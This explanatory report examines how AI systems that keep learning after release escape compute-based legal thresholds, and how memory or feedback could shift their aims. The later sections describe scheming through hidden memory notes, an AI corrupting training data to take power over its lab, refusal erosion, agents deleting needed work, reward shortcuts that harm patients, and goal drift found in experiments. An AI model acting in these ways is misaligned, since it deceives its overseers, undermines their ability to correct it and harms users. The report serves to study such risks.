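Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token. (Some designs use only part of the network at a time.) Its developer trains it on a billion new tokens a day and adjusts all the weights. The Commission's formula gives

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{9} = 6 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP per day}$$

At this rate, learning after release takes a long time to reach any of the legal limits.

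| Starting point | Limit | Computation still needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, retrained by its own developer | EU threshold, 10^25 | 10^24 | 4.6 years |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, modified by another company | One-third rule | 1.7 × 10^25 | 76 years |
| Systemic-risk model of unknown size, modified by another company | One-third rule, fallback version | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 years |
| 9 × 10^25 FLOP, retrained by its own developer | California's threshold, 10^26 | 10^25 | 46 years |

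The example's numbers are hypothetical, and a busier product would take less time. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users in each five-hour cycle. If a developer trained the example model on ten billion tokens a day, the 4.6 years would fall to about five and a half months and the 76 years to under eight years.

The time to reach the threshold also depends on whether the computation used to generate CodeBot's answers to customers counts. Suppose the developer trains on one answer in ten and the Commission wants the computation for all ten included. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so each token of training data adds 26 FLOP per parameter (10 × 2 + 6), and the model in the first row reaches the EU threshold in just over a year.

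Even a complete count would be imprecise, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. For a reported figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, this allows an error of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about twelve years of learning at the original rate. A developer near the threshold could therefore know exactly how much its model had learned since release and still not know whether the model had crossed the threshold.

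Personal copies raise a different problem, which is whether to count their learning separately or together. Suppose a million customers each have a copy of the model that learns from 100,000 tokens a day. Each copy uses about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP a year, so one that started at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 46,000 years to reach the EU threshold. Together the copies use about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year. If all their learning counted toward a single total, the model would cross the threshold in 17 days.

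The guidelines don't specify whether to add up the compute used to train copies of a model that each learn from one customer, or to count each copy separately. Adding it up fits the European Commission's treatment of all of a provider's later development as part of one model's life. But the total is supposed to indicate what a model can do, and no copy has learned from more than its own customer. If the developer merged the copies' weights into one model, it would have a much weaker case for counting them separately, because the Commission counts the compute used to train weights that a developer combines.

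Developers would probably build personal copies with a method such as LoRA, which still passes the error back through the whole network but doesn't calculate a change for each original weight. This saves roughly a third of the computation, which makes little difference to either result.

### Why memory does not register

When CodeBot saves a note that a team writes dates with the year first, it trains on no tokens, so the formula gives zero training compute. A system could add to its memory for years without increasing its training compute total.

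Producing the memories takes computation. If a background process read 100,000 tokens a day for each of a million users, the example model would use about 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day, more than thirty times as much as the daily training in the table. But this is computation for running the model. The Commission's general rule, which covers all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, provides only a weak argument for counting it, because the notes are stored outside the model and do not change it. The most common form of learning after release therefore probably adds nothing to the total in any of the three jurisdictions.

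Models that train while people use them, such as those based on Google's Titans design, would be harder to classify. Taken literally, the Commission's rule about computation that contributes to weight changes would count some of the computation from everyday use. It is unclear whether that computation would still count if the operator discarded the weight changes at the end of each session.

### What EU developers above the threshold must do

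The AI Act does much better at following changes in a model that it already covers. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks continuously, throughout the model's life. The European Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions. Providers must also keep their technical documentation up to date. None of these duties depends on how much computation a change took. (The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems that keep learning, such as some medical devices.)

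The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the Act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the Code deals with models that change. Under Measure 1.2, signatories evaluate a model at trigger points throughout its life. They can define these points by changes in training computation, inference computation (the amount used to run the model), or "affordances" (the tools and access the model has).

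Signatories explain to the AI Office in a Model Report why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to more tools, and increased inference computation. Signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

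These measures can pick up changes that the compute count misses. If a developer gave CodeBot a memory that let it continue a job for weeks, the training total would stay the same, but CodeBot might be able to carry out a long cyberattack that it would have lost track of before. This new ability could well undermine the explanation in CodeBot's Model Report. It is less clear that a signatory would have to act on the contents of one customer's memory files, even if a bad note in them made CodeBot behave dangerously for that customer.

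Companies that don't sign the Code have to show in some other way that they comply. The Commission warns them to expect more requests for information, including about modifications over a model's life.

A company can also argue to the Commission that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not present systemic risk. If it succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A model exempted because it was weak at programming might lose the exemption after a few months of learning from programmers.

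### What California and New York require after a change

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

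California's statute doesn't define a substantial modification. It requires larger developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to write a framework, and neither the statute nor a published policy specifies which changes count as substantial for them.

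The duty also assumes that a company deploys a modified version at an identifiable moment. Cursor's process has almost five such moments a day, and companies are unlikely to adopt a definition that requires them to publish a report for each one. A model that changed its own weights on a customer's computer might have no such moment after its first release.

California requires large developers to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send the summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This requirement doesn't cover risks from customers' use. Developers must also review their safety frameworks once a year, but this is a review of company policy and need not involve retesting a model.

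Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that injures someone. The duty to report applies whether the problem existed at release or developed later, but usually only after the harm has happened.

New York's duties are similar. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, developers will have to publish a report when they deploy a substantially modified frontier model. Large developers will again explain in their own frameworks when a modification is big enough to require a report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, much shorter than California's. Large developers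 must also register with the state and renew every two years, Kwon and Casper note.

A more important difference may be that New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, with what Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad rulemaking authority. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, also highlights this power. The office could presumably define "substantially modified" itself, while California would probably need a new law to do so.

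### Many small changes

Kwon and Casper object that such rules can miss a large change made in small steps. They imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily throughout February while connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March the system may be able to do much more. But if each step was immaterial under the company's criteria, the company has not had to disclose anything. Their paper is about systems that companies use internally, where no customer would notice a difference. The same reasoning applies to public systems that learn continuously, especially if each customer sees only their own copy.

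In March, for example, CodeBot complied with three of the testers' 2,000 requests for malware. Suppose its developer retrains it every day, and each update makes it comply with one more request from the same set. The developer's policy is to publish a new report if an update raises the compliance rate by more than one percentage point, or 20 requests.

If the developer compares each version with the one from the day before, the policy never applies, even though CodeBot complies with 203 of the requests, about one in ten, after 200 days. If the developer compares each version with the one in its last report, it has to publish on day 21. The choice of baseline matters far more here than whether the limit is one percentage point or two. A single update would also be nearly impossible to judge, because one extra failure in two thousand could easily be chance.

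The objection is weaker in the EU than in the American states. The test in Measure 7.6 is whether the explanation in the last Model Report still holds, so a signatory should consider everything that has changed since that report rather than compare each update only with the previous one. The six-month rule also limits how long a series of small changes to the most capable models can go unreported.

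Still, the company uses its own evidence to judge whether the explanation holds, and Kwon and Casper stress that no independent party routinely checks. A company that rarely tests is also less likely to find "reasonable grounds" for an update, although its duty to assess risks continuously should prevent this.

In California, a large developer writes the criterion itself. It could choose the previous day's version of its model as the baseline and appear to comply with SB 53. But it would have to publish a description of its approach, so researchers and journalists could point out the flaw.

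A compute total doesn't have this weakness, because every update, however small, adds to it. But the total shows little about what the updates did. The 200 updates that made CodeBot comply with a tenth of malware requests would add about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP at the rate in the earlier example, or just over 1% of the EU threshold.

### Is a first filter enough?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter, so they would not find these results damaging. Computation suits that job because developers can estimate it before training and measure it easily, and outsiders can check it to some extent. They think regulators should then use tests of the model itself to decide what the developer has to do. On this view, nobody should expect the threshold to register a note about date formats.

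This answer works well for models that were above the threshold at release. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is already over the EU's threshold, and its provider has duties for the rest of the model's life. Adding another 1% to the total doesn't change that. Any problem lies in the later checks, such as who decides whether a change is material.

The defence is weaker for models that start below the threshold. A filter that developers apply only once, at release, works well if a model that was unremarkable then stays that way. CodeBot, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, might learn useful attack techniques from security researchers in its first month, but its compute count would take 4.6 years to reach the threshold. If it learned them through memory, the count would never reach the threshold.

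Computation is also likely to be a poorer guide to what a model learns after release than to what it learns in its original training. Pre-training spreads a huge amount of computation over general text, and models pre-trained with more tend to be better at most things. Training on users' reactions is much more selective. For example, Composer began making invalid tool calls because of a flaw in its reward, and the amount of computation had little to do with it. A threshold meant to track capability is especially unlikely to register a change in disposition, such as a growing willingness to help anonymous users write malware.

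The EU has a partial remedy, because the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Reaching the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets the legal test, which is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A CodeBot that reached that level by learning after release would therefore be covered. But someone would first have to notice, and a provider below the threshold has no systemic-risk duties requiring it to check. The test also measures only capability, so a model that had just become less careful might not meet it.

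California has no such power of designation. Its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider how early developers can know that the law covers them, and prefer definitions that let them know sooner. A definition that depended on learning after release would do badly on this criterion, because a developer cannot know before training how much its model will later learn from customers.

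## How could memory or further learning change what a system aims at?

An AI system could come to pursue different aims after release without anyone attacking it or deciding to change it. If it has persistent memory, it might save a new belief that alters how it applies its values, or slowly accumulate entries that favour a harmful aim. If its weights also change, users' feedback could train it to refuse less often, and training on unrelated material could damage its earlier safety training. Each of these arguments about what could happen has at least one doubtful step. Memory could also make a system's aims more stable, because people can read and correct what it has stored.

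### New beliefs, old values

What an agent does depends on its beliefs as well as its values. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that an agent with memory can therefore change its aims in practice even if its underlying values stay the same. Seth Herd is a former neuroscience researcher who works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.)

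He imagines an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. While working, it concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and saves that conclusion. Nobody has changed the value itself, but the agent may now refuse to shut down another AI program because it believes that would harm a person.

Herd's argument assumes that developers will give agents memory because it makes them more useful. Products such as Dots have since supported this assumption. He compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never gets better at the job. He also assumes that agents will mostly save conclusions that affect how they act, since others are hardly worth saving. Some of those conclusions will affect how an agent interprets its values, as well as how it carries out its tasks.

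It would be hard to block only the conclusions that bear on values, because a note that AI agents are a kind of person looks much like a note about which folder holds the company's reports. Suppose CodeBot has instructions never to delete work that a colleague might still need, and it notes that this team doesn't need branches (separate lines of work on the code) older than a month. A reviewer checking that note for bad values would find none. The note is useful until CodeBot relies on it to delete the branches of a colleague who is on long leave and still needs them.

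The weakest step is from saving a belief to acting on it. The system has to retrieve the entry at the right moment and give it more weight than what it learned in training. In a comment on Herd's post, the writer Gwern said that ChatGPT either had access to something from another session or didn't, which suggested that it was looking up separate snippets. A conclusion stored this way has no effect on a conversation unless the system retrieves it.

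Memories can also change behaviour even if they contain no beliefs about values. DeChant (2025) notes in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that language models imitate the examples in their context, and that several hundred examples can override a model's safeguards. An agent that remembered skipping enough safety checks might skip the next one too. Stored preferences can have a similar effect. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* that memories of a user's impatience or thrift changed agents' actions in situations where those preferences didn't apply.

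### Could an agent reason its way to new goals?

Herd's example of the word "people" assumes that an agent will think about its own values. He defends this assumption in a second essay, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Herd, 2025). Suppose a user asks an agent whether a product is any good, and the agent begins by sorting the real reviews from the fakes. When it finishes, it has to recall why it was sorting them to know what to do next. If it then asks the same question about the whole task, it is asking why it does what users request. The answer is unclear because its deepest goals exist only as tendencies that training left in its weights.

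Training on long tasks penalises an agent that abandons its task for another. Herd expects this to make the agent only just resistant enough to changing goals during training, because the penalties stop once it no longer does so. If the agent meets a stronger reason to reconsider its goals after release, it may change them despite this training.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) suggests other possible triggers for this kind of reflection, such as a conflict between being helpful and being honest, or a situation in which nobody knows what people would want. Developers may also encourage it. Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have in a constitution, where it also says it hopes Claude will endorse them after careful reflection. An agent with persistent memory can save its conclusions, and if many copies share that memory, all of them can read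 those conclusions.

Herd thinks that an agent that keeps reflecting might gradually make its values consistent, which he calls "value crystallization". This could end in reflective stability, where the agent has examined its goals and no longer sees a reason to change them. The process might begin when the agent realises that it can't pursue all its goals at full effort. For example, an agent that wants to make a billion paperclips and collect a million stamps has to decide which to work on first. If it doesn't, it risks neglecting the goal it cares about most, so it has a reason to rank its goals and save the ranking for later.

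A saved ranking might preserve good values. Herd once hoped this would happen almost by default, but he now thinks that is unlikely. An agent about to settle its priorities has a reason to check first which goals really matter, and doing so could lead it to reinterpret those goals.

The outcome might also depend on the order of events. One copy of CodeBot might miss a deadline in its first week and record that speed matters most, while another causes a server failure and records that caution matters most. If each copy interprets later events in light of its note, the two could end up with very different priorities despite the same weights.

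The commenter plex took Herd's first post to describe one of the main reasons most current alignment work will fail on future systems. Herd replied that a learning agent still has a language model at its core, so work on aligning that model remains useful but probably leaves a gap. Another commenter, StanislavKrym, suggested that an AI might decide that its own widespread use was bad for humanity and stop cooperating. Herd said this was one of many conclusions an agent might reach, and that it was very hard to predict which.

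A comment on the second essay raises the more serious difficulty that an agent may be able to think about a goal without being able to change it. People can question whether they want to feel thirst, but they can't decide to stop feeling it. Developers have put enormous amounts of computation into making models follow instructions, so the goal of following them may be just as hard to reason away. This is a good reason to doubt that the goal would vanish, but behaviour could still change. A few people have refused to drink while still feeling thirsty, and an agent could go on following instructions while changing its mind about what counts as an instruction.

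*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026), a companion to the post on continual learning and alignment, takes seriously two further reasons to doubt that agents' goals will change. Agents may reflect only on their strategies, not on their top-level goals. Or they may examine those goals and keep them because alignment training had already given them good enough motivations.

### Selection among memories

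A harmful aim might also spread because a system copies it more often than its other memories. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), by Alex Mallen, explains how this could turn an AI that schemes occasionally into one that schemes consistently. Scheming here means covertly working towards aims the developer would reject.

In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its lab handles AI welfare. Usually it responds trivially, such as by replacing filler text in other models' inputs with more pleasant text. Occasionally it writes a note, in a form that people can't read, to make later copies care more about the issue. Over time the concern might become strong enough for the AI to try to take power over the lab, for instance by secretly corrupting the data used to train future models. Mallen allows that the original concern might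 be justified.

He argues that aims involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way. A system trying to shape the future has a reason to pass its aims on to later copies, unlike one trying only to finish today's task. He also considers many of these aims dangerous.

Even a small advantage in copying can matter if it lasts. Suppose that 0.1% of the entries in a store favour a harmful aim, and that each time the system rewrites the store it copies them 5% more often than the rest. The ratio of harmful entries to other entries then grows by a factor of 1.05 per round. If $p_n$ is the harmful share after $n$ rounds,

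$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 1.05^n$$

The harmful entries make up half the store when this ratio reaches 1, which requires $1.05^n = 999$. That takes $\ln 999 / \ln 1.05$, or about 142 rounds, which is less than five months if the system rewrites its memory every night. The share grows slowly at first, reaching about 1% after 47 rounds and 10% after 97.

The spread could easily fail. Deleting one in twenty of the harmful entries each round would stop it, since 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1. In a store of a thousand entries, 0.1% is a single note, which could disappear by chance before the system has made many copies. If the number of copies of each note per round follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.05, the note and its copies have only about a 9% chance of lasting indefinitely. But if the system copied harmful entries twice as often as the others,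 they would fill half the store in ten rounds, and a check would have to delete half of them each round to stop the spread.

It is unclear whether harmful entries would have any advantage. A memory system normally keeps what helps with the work, and a complaint about AI welfare doesn't help repair a program. Mallen answers that the AI would spread such notes on purpose, but this assumes that it already schemes occasionally and can do so without getting caught. Harmful notes could also spread by accident. If CodeBot noted that asking permission slows the team down, it might repeat the note after every job it finished quickly without asking. Mallen expects companies to block accidental spread if its effects are noticeable, and worries more about an AI that tries to get around their safeguards.

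In 2025 he called the risk speculative because nobody had seen a clear example. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether a harmful goal can pass through memory to a later, well-behaved agent. They had to induce the goal by prompting, because current models generally don't pursue such goals.

Selection among memories doesn't require changing the weights. It is more dangerous if many copies share one store, as when several coding agents on the same project read and edit a single instruction file. Mallen thinks that regular retraining on recent conversations and events could serve the same purpose as a shared store. Reinforcement learning from people's reactions is less likely to do so, because people decide which behaviour to strengthen and the AI has no direct way to pass on a message.

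### Feedback and overwriting

Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes two ways CodeBot could become less safe as its weights change. One is refusal erosion, in which training on user satisfaction teaches CodeBot to give in when users object to a refusal, for instance by saying they are security professionals running a test.

Many users who object to a refusal are honest, but some may not be. Suppose that 100 people object and five of them mean harm. If CodeBot complies, all 100 are satisfied, and the harm falls on other people, whose reactions never reach the training data. Feedback of this kind would therefore favour compliance even if 95 of the 100 meant harm.

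CodeBot could also lose its safety training through catastrophic forgetting, just as it could lose its ability to write Python while learning Rust. This could happen even if no user ever argued with a refusal.

The difference between the two shows up in a single small training step. Let $L$ be the error that the new training tries to reduce, and $R$ the model's error on requests it ought to refuse. A step of size $\epsilon$ changes $R$ by approximately

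$$\Delta R \approx -\epsilon\, \nabla L \cdot \nabla R$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step also improves refusals. Rewarding compliance with harmful requests makes the gradients point in opposite directions, so each step makes refusals worse. Training on a programming language has no such consistent effect. One step may improve refusals slightly and the next may weaken them, but nothing in the data corrects any damage that builds up.

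The two problems therefore need different remedies. Mixing old safety examples into the new data supplies the correction that the programming lessons lacked. This works less well against refusal erosion, because the feedback keeps training the system to refuse less, so the developer would do better to change the reward.

The case for refusal erosion depends on the developer rewarding user satisfaction without penalising harmful compliance. Developers can correct such problems when they notice them, as Cursor did when it changed Composer's reward after finding that the model was avoiding difficult edits. But harmful compliance is harder to notice, because a user who gets working malware has no reason to complain. The weakest assumption in the case for overwriting is that updates will be large or narrow enough to disturb the safety training, since developers have several ways to limit forgetting.

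A developer can choose training tasks with safety in mind before release, but a system that keeps learning on the job learns from whatever its work rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who become less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours. It also warns that the different kinds of change could compound. For example, an agent might learn from its work a bad habit that appears only in some situations, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and then pass that goal to other copies through shared memory.

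CodeBot could also become more compliant through memory alone, by saving a note that this team's security requests are always legitimate. It might then respond to the team's next request as it would after retraining, but somebody could delete the note.

### How memory could keep a system's aims stable

The opposing case depends on the ability to delete a note. DeChant argues that developers could build memories that people can read, delete and detach from the rest of the system. By contrast, researchers can sometimes recover information that developers thought they had removed from a model's weights. An agent could also find much of what a model knows about the world again on the internet. The agent's own history usually isn't there, so deleting a memory of it can be more effective than deleting a fact.

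DeChant also recommends that agents be unable to edit their memories once formed. Otherwise, an agent that earned rewards by reporting on its own work might find it easier to change the record than to do the work. In many current products, agents write and revise their own notes, contrary to this recommendation.

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues more broadly that agents built around a language model, with their goals stored in plain language, behave predictably because they act on beliefs and desires that people can understand. But as Herd's example of the word "people" shows, someone can read the goal in a file without knowing how the model will interpret it. Herd once hoped to keep the language model largely free of goals and supply them through prompts, but he now expects developers to train models to be more goal-directed.

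A written goal can still help an agent stay on course during a long job. Agents often choose steps that make sense at the time but lead away from the overall objective. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, reports that keeping the high-level goal explicit and persistent reduces this drift. If CodeBot reloads the instruction not to change the tests at the start of every session, it is less likely to stray from that instruction later in the job.

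But the record has to stay accurate. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored information can drift when a system repeatedly summarises its own summaries. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping the words "unless the programmer asks" from an instruction. After 50 rewrites, the chance that those words remain is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. Keeping the original instruction in a file that the system can read but not rewrite would avoid this.

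A well-aligned system might also use its memory to correct itself. If CodeBot recorded that it had loosened a test on Tuesday and that the programmer had to undo the change, it could avoid loosening tests that way again. An agent that remembers its past actions can also explain them better, if it is honest. One commenter on the 2026 post about alignment added that persistence lets an AI make commitments and deals, which are of little use to a system that forgets them. These benefits depend on the system having good aims to start with, because memory would preserve bad priorities just as well.

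A drawback of readable memory is that it is easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is in a few text files, a person or the agent itself can give another agent the same learning by copying the files. Copying a change in the weights usually requires access to the weights.

### What would count against each argument?

Researchers could test several of these arguments on existing models. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests testing whether reflection changes a model's values by giving the model a list of principles and inviting it to revise them. A fresh copy then receives the revised list, and this repeats until a copy makes no changes. Another proposal is to train a model to pursue one goal in some contexts and a conflicting goal in others, then observe how it chooses between them when both apply.

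| Argument | What has to change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New beliefs redirect old values | Memory | Agents retrieve conclusions that bear on their values but act as they did before |
| Reflection leads to new goals | Memory | Agents reflect only on strategy, or keep returning to their original principles |
| Harmful entries spread | Memory, especially if shared | Harmful entries that researchers plant become rarer as the system rewrites its store |
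| Feedback erodes refusals | Weights, or notes about users | Refusals of harmful requests hold steady even when users reward compliance |
| New training overwrites safety training | Weights | Refusals survive long training on unrelated material |
| A written record keeps goals stable | Memory | Agents drift as far with the original goal in view as without it |

The arguments about memory are easier to test than those about further learning, because researchers can run the same model with and without its stored memories. To separate refusal erosion from overwriting, they would have to train two copies from the same starting point and exclude every conversation involving a refusal from one copy's data. If that copy also became more willing to help with malware, users' reactions to refusals could not fully explain the change.

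A short experiment that found no spread of harmful entries would be weak evidence that they don't spread. In the earlier example, such entries still make up only about 1% of the store after 47 rounds.

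## What have experiments and incidents shown about drift?

In experiments, AI agents have strayed from goals that researchers set them, refused fewer harmful requests after saving notes on harmless work, and agreed with users too readily after reading profiles of those users. OpenAI has also released models with habits it did not intend, which it traced at least partly to the rewards used in training. None of these studies or incidents shows a system acquiring a lasting aim of its own. Newer models often resist drift better than older ones, but results vary widely between models, and none of the experiments tested the strongest models on sale in December 2026.

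### Losing a goal during one long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by having AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt (standing instructions at the start of an agent's context) set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock suited either that goal or a competing one, such as maximising profit. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the competing goal but never directly told it to switch.

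For comparison, each agent also ran the fund with the same goal and no pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that went into the right stocks in this baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure, the drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that puts 80% into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The score is the drop from the baseline, so it excludes mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

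Final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal when the prompt simply stated the goal. Drift fell sharply for every model when the prompt also described the stated goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other goal. An operator could therefore prevent much of this drift by writing firmer instructions.

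In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch back, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. The other models were also worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

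The agents may have drifted because they copied what they had already done. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, drift mostly fell to low levels, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random text, agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

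*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted in 30 quarters. The prompt was more explicit than the one in the 2025 study, but GPT-4o mini still drifted under it, so the wording can't fully explain why the newer models didn't drift.

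The newer models did worse when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. They received the full record of its 30 quarters and ran the fund for another ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept investing in the wrong stocks. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the right goal.

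An agent that reads a weaker agent's notes might pick up bad habits in the same way. However, a full transcript contains many more examples of the wrong behaviour than a short note, and the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted into another session.

In another test, each model ran the fund for profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. If a developer corrects an agent's instructions halfway through a job, the agent's past actions may therefore influence it more than the correction does.

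These results depend on the setting. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a hospital emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first and pressure to put the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers ran each of these tests just five times. The score counts treating the sickest patients first as drift, so a high score means the agent departed from its instructions, not necessarily that it did something worse.

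Some of the measured drift was probably confusion. GPT-5-mini did not fully pursue its assigned goal until the researchers told it explicitly that its budget included the stocks it already held. Neither study tested goals that a model acquires in training, which might be either more or less stable than goals given in a prompt.

### Can harmless experience weaken refusals?

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change themselves as they work. They call it "misevolution" when this goes wrong without an attacker, and they tested changes to memory, weights, tools and workflows separately.

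The memory experiment used a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which worked through a standard set of software problems three times and saved the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25% of requests, it neither refused nor succeeded in producing harmful code.

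That is a large change, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison of one model. The notes also made the prompt longer, which might have weakened refusals whatever the notes contained. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for prompt length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They had agents complete harmless tasks and save lessons from them, with the weights fixed, and then tested the agents on harmful requests. In a control condition, they removed the lessons and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount.

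The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that the agents carried out.

| Model | Before saving lessons | With lessons | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The control results are close to the originals, so the content of the lessons caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues explain that lessons from successful work describe how to finish a task but not when to decline one. Retrieving more lessons at once made agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless alone. In household simulations, compliance with harmful requests rose early and did not return to its starting level in any of the seven models tested.

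Part of this increase reflects greater capability rather than a weaker tendency to refuse. The researchers reviewed cases in which saved lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, they attributed 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, to lessons that helped the agent format its actions correctly. In those cases, the agent may have been just as willing to comply before but unable to do so.

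Adding lessons about refusing harmful requests reduced the damage, but it also made agents refuse harmless ones. Shao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy: they told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. This raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Removing the memory may work better. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful changes in memory, compared models with and without a collection of memories that researchers wrote to look like the result of earlier learning. It reports substantially fewer unsafe responses without them. This suggests that the change was in the stored text, which an operator could delete. However, the researchers' collection may be more harmful than one that builds up naturally.

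### Learning the wrong lesson from a reward

An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue good ratings even when this harms someone. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of an agent's work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. They then gave seven models a new request for which the shortcut was a bad idea. Several models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut more than 60% of the time. No model took it without the histories. In one example, a medical agent that had earned praise for reassuring people suggested deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound.

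The researchers also let a customer-service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated exchanges, with ten test questions after every ten exchanges. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By exchange 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings. This was a single run on an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, but it shows that one memorable success can abruptly change an agent's behaviour.

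Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that such changes can reinforce themselves. They use "alignment tipping" to mean a shift from behaviour that training instilled to behaviour that is rewarded in use. They mostly tested small Qwen3 models with four or eight billion parameters, some of which they had first trained to behave in a particular way.

In their mathematics test, an agent lost 0.7 points for using a coding tool or 0.2 for answering directly. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On easy problems that the agent would get right either way, it therefore nets 1.0 by answering directly and only 0.5 by using the tool. On hard problems, the tool is worth the extra 0.5-point deduction if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points (0.5/5). An agent that has seen only easy problems therefore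 has evidence that the tool lowers its score, even if using it would be the better choice on the next hard problem.

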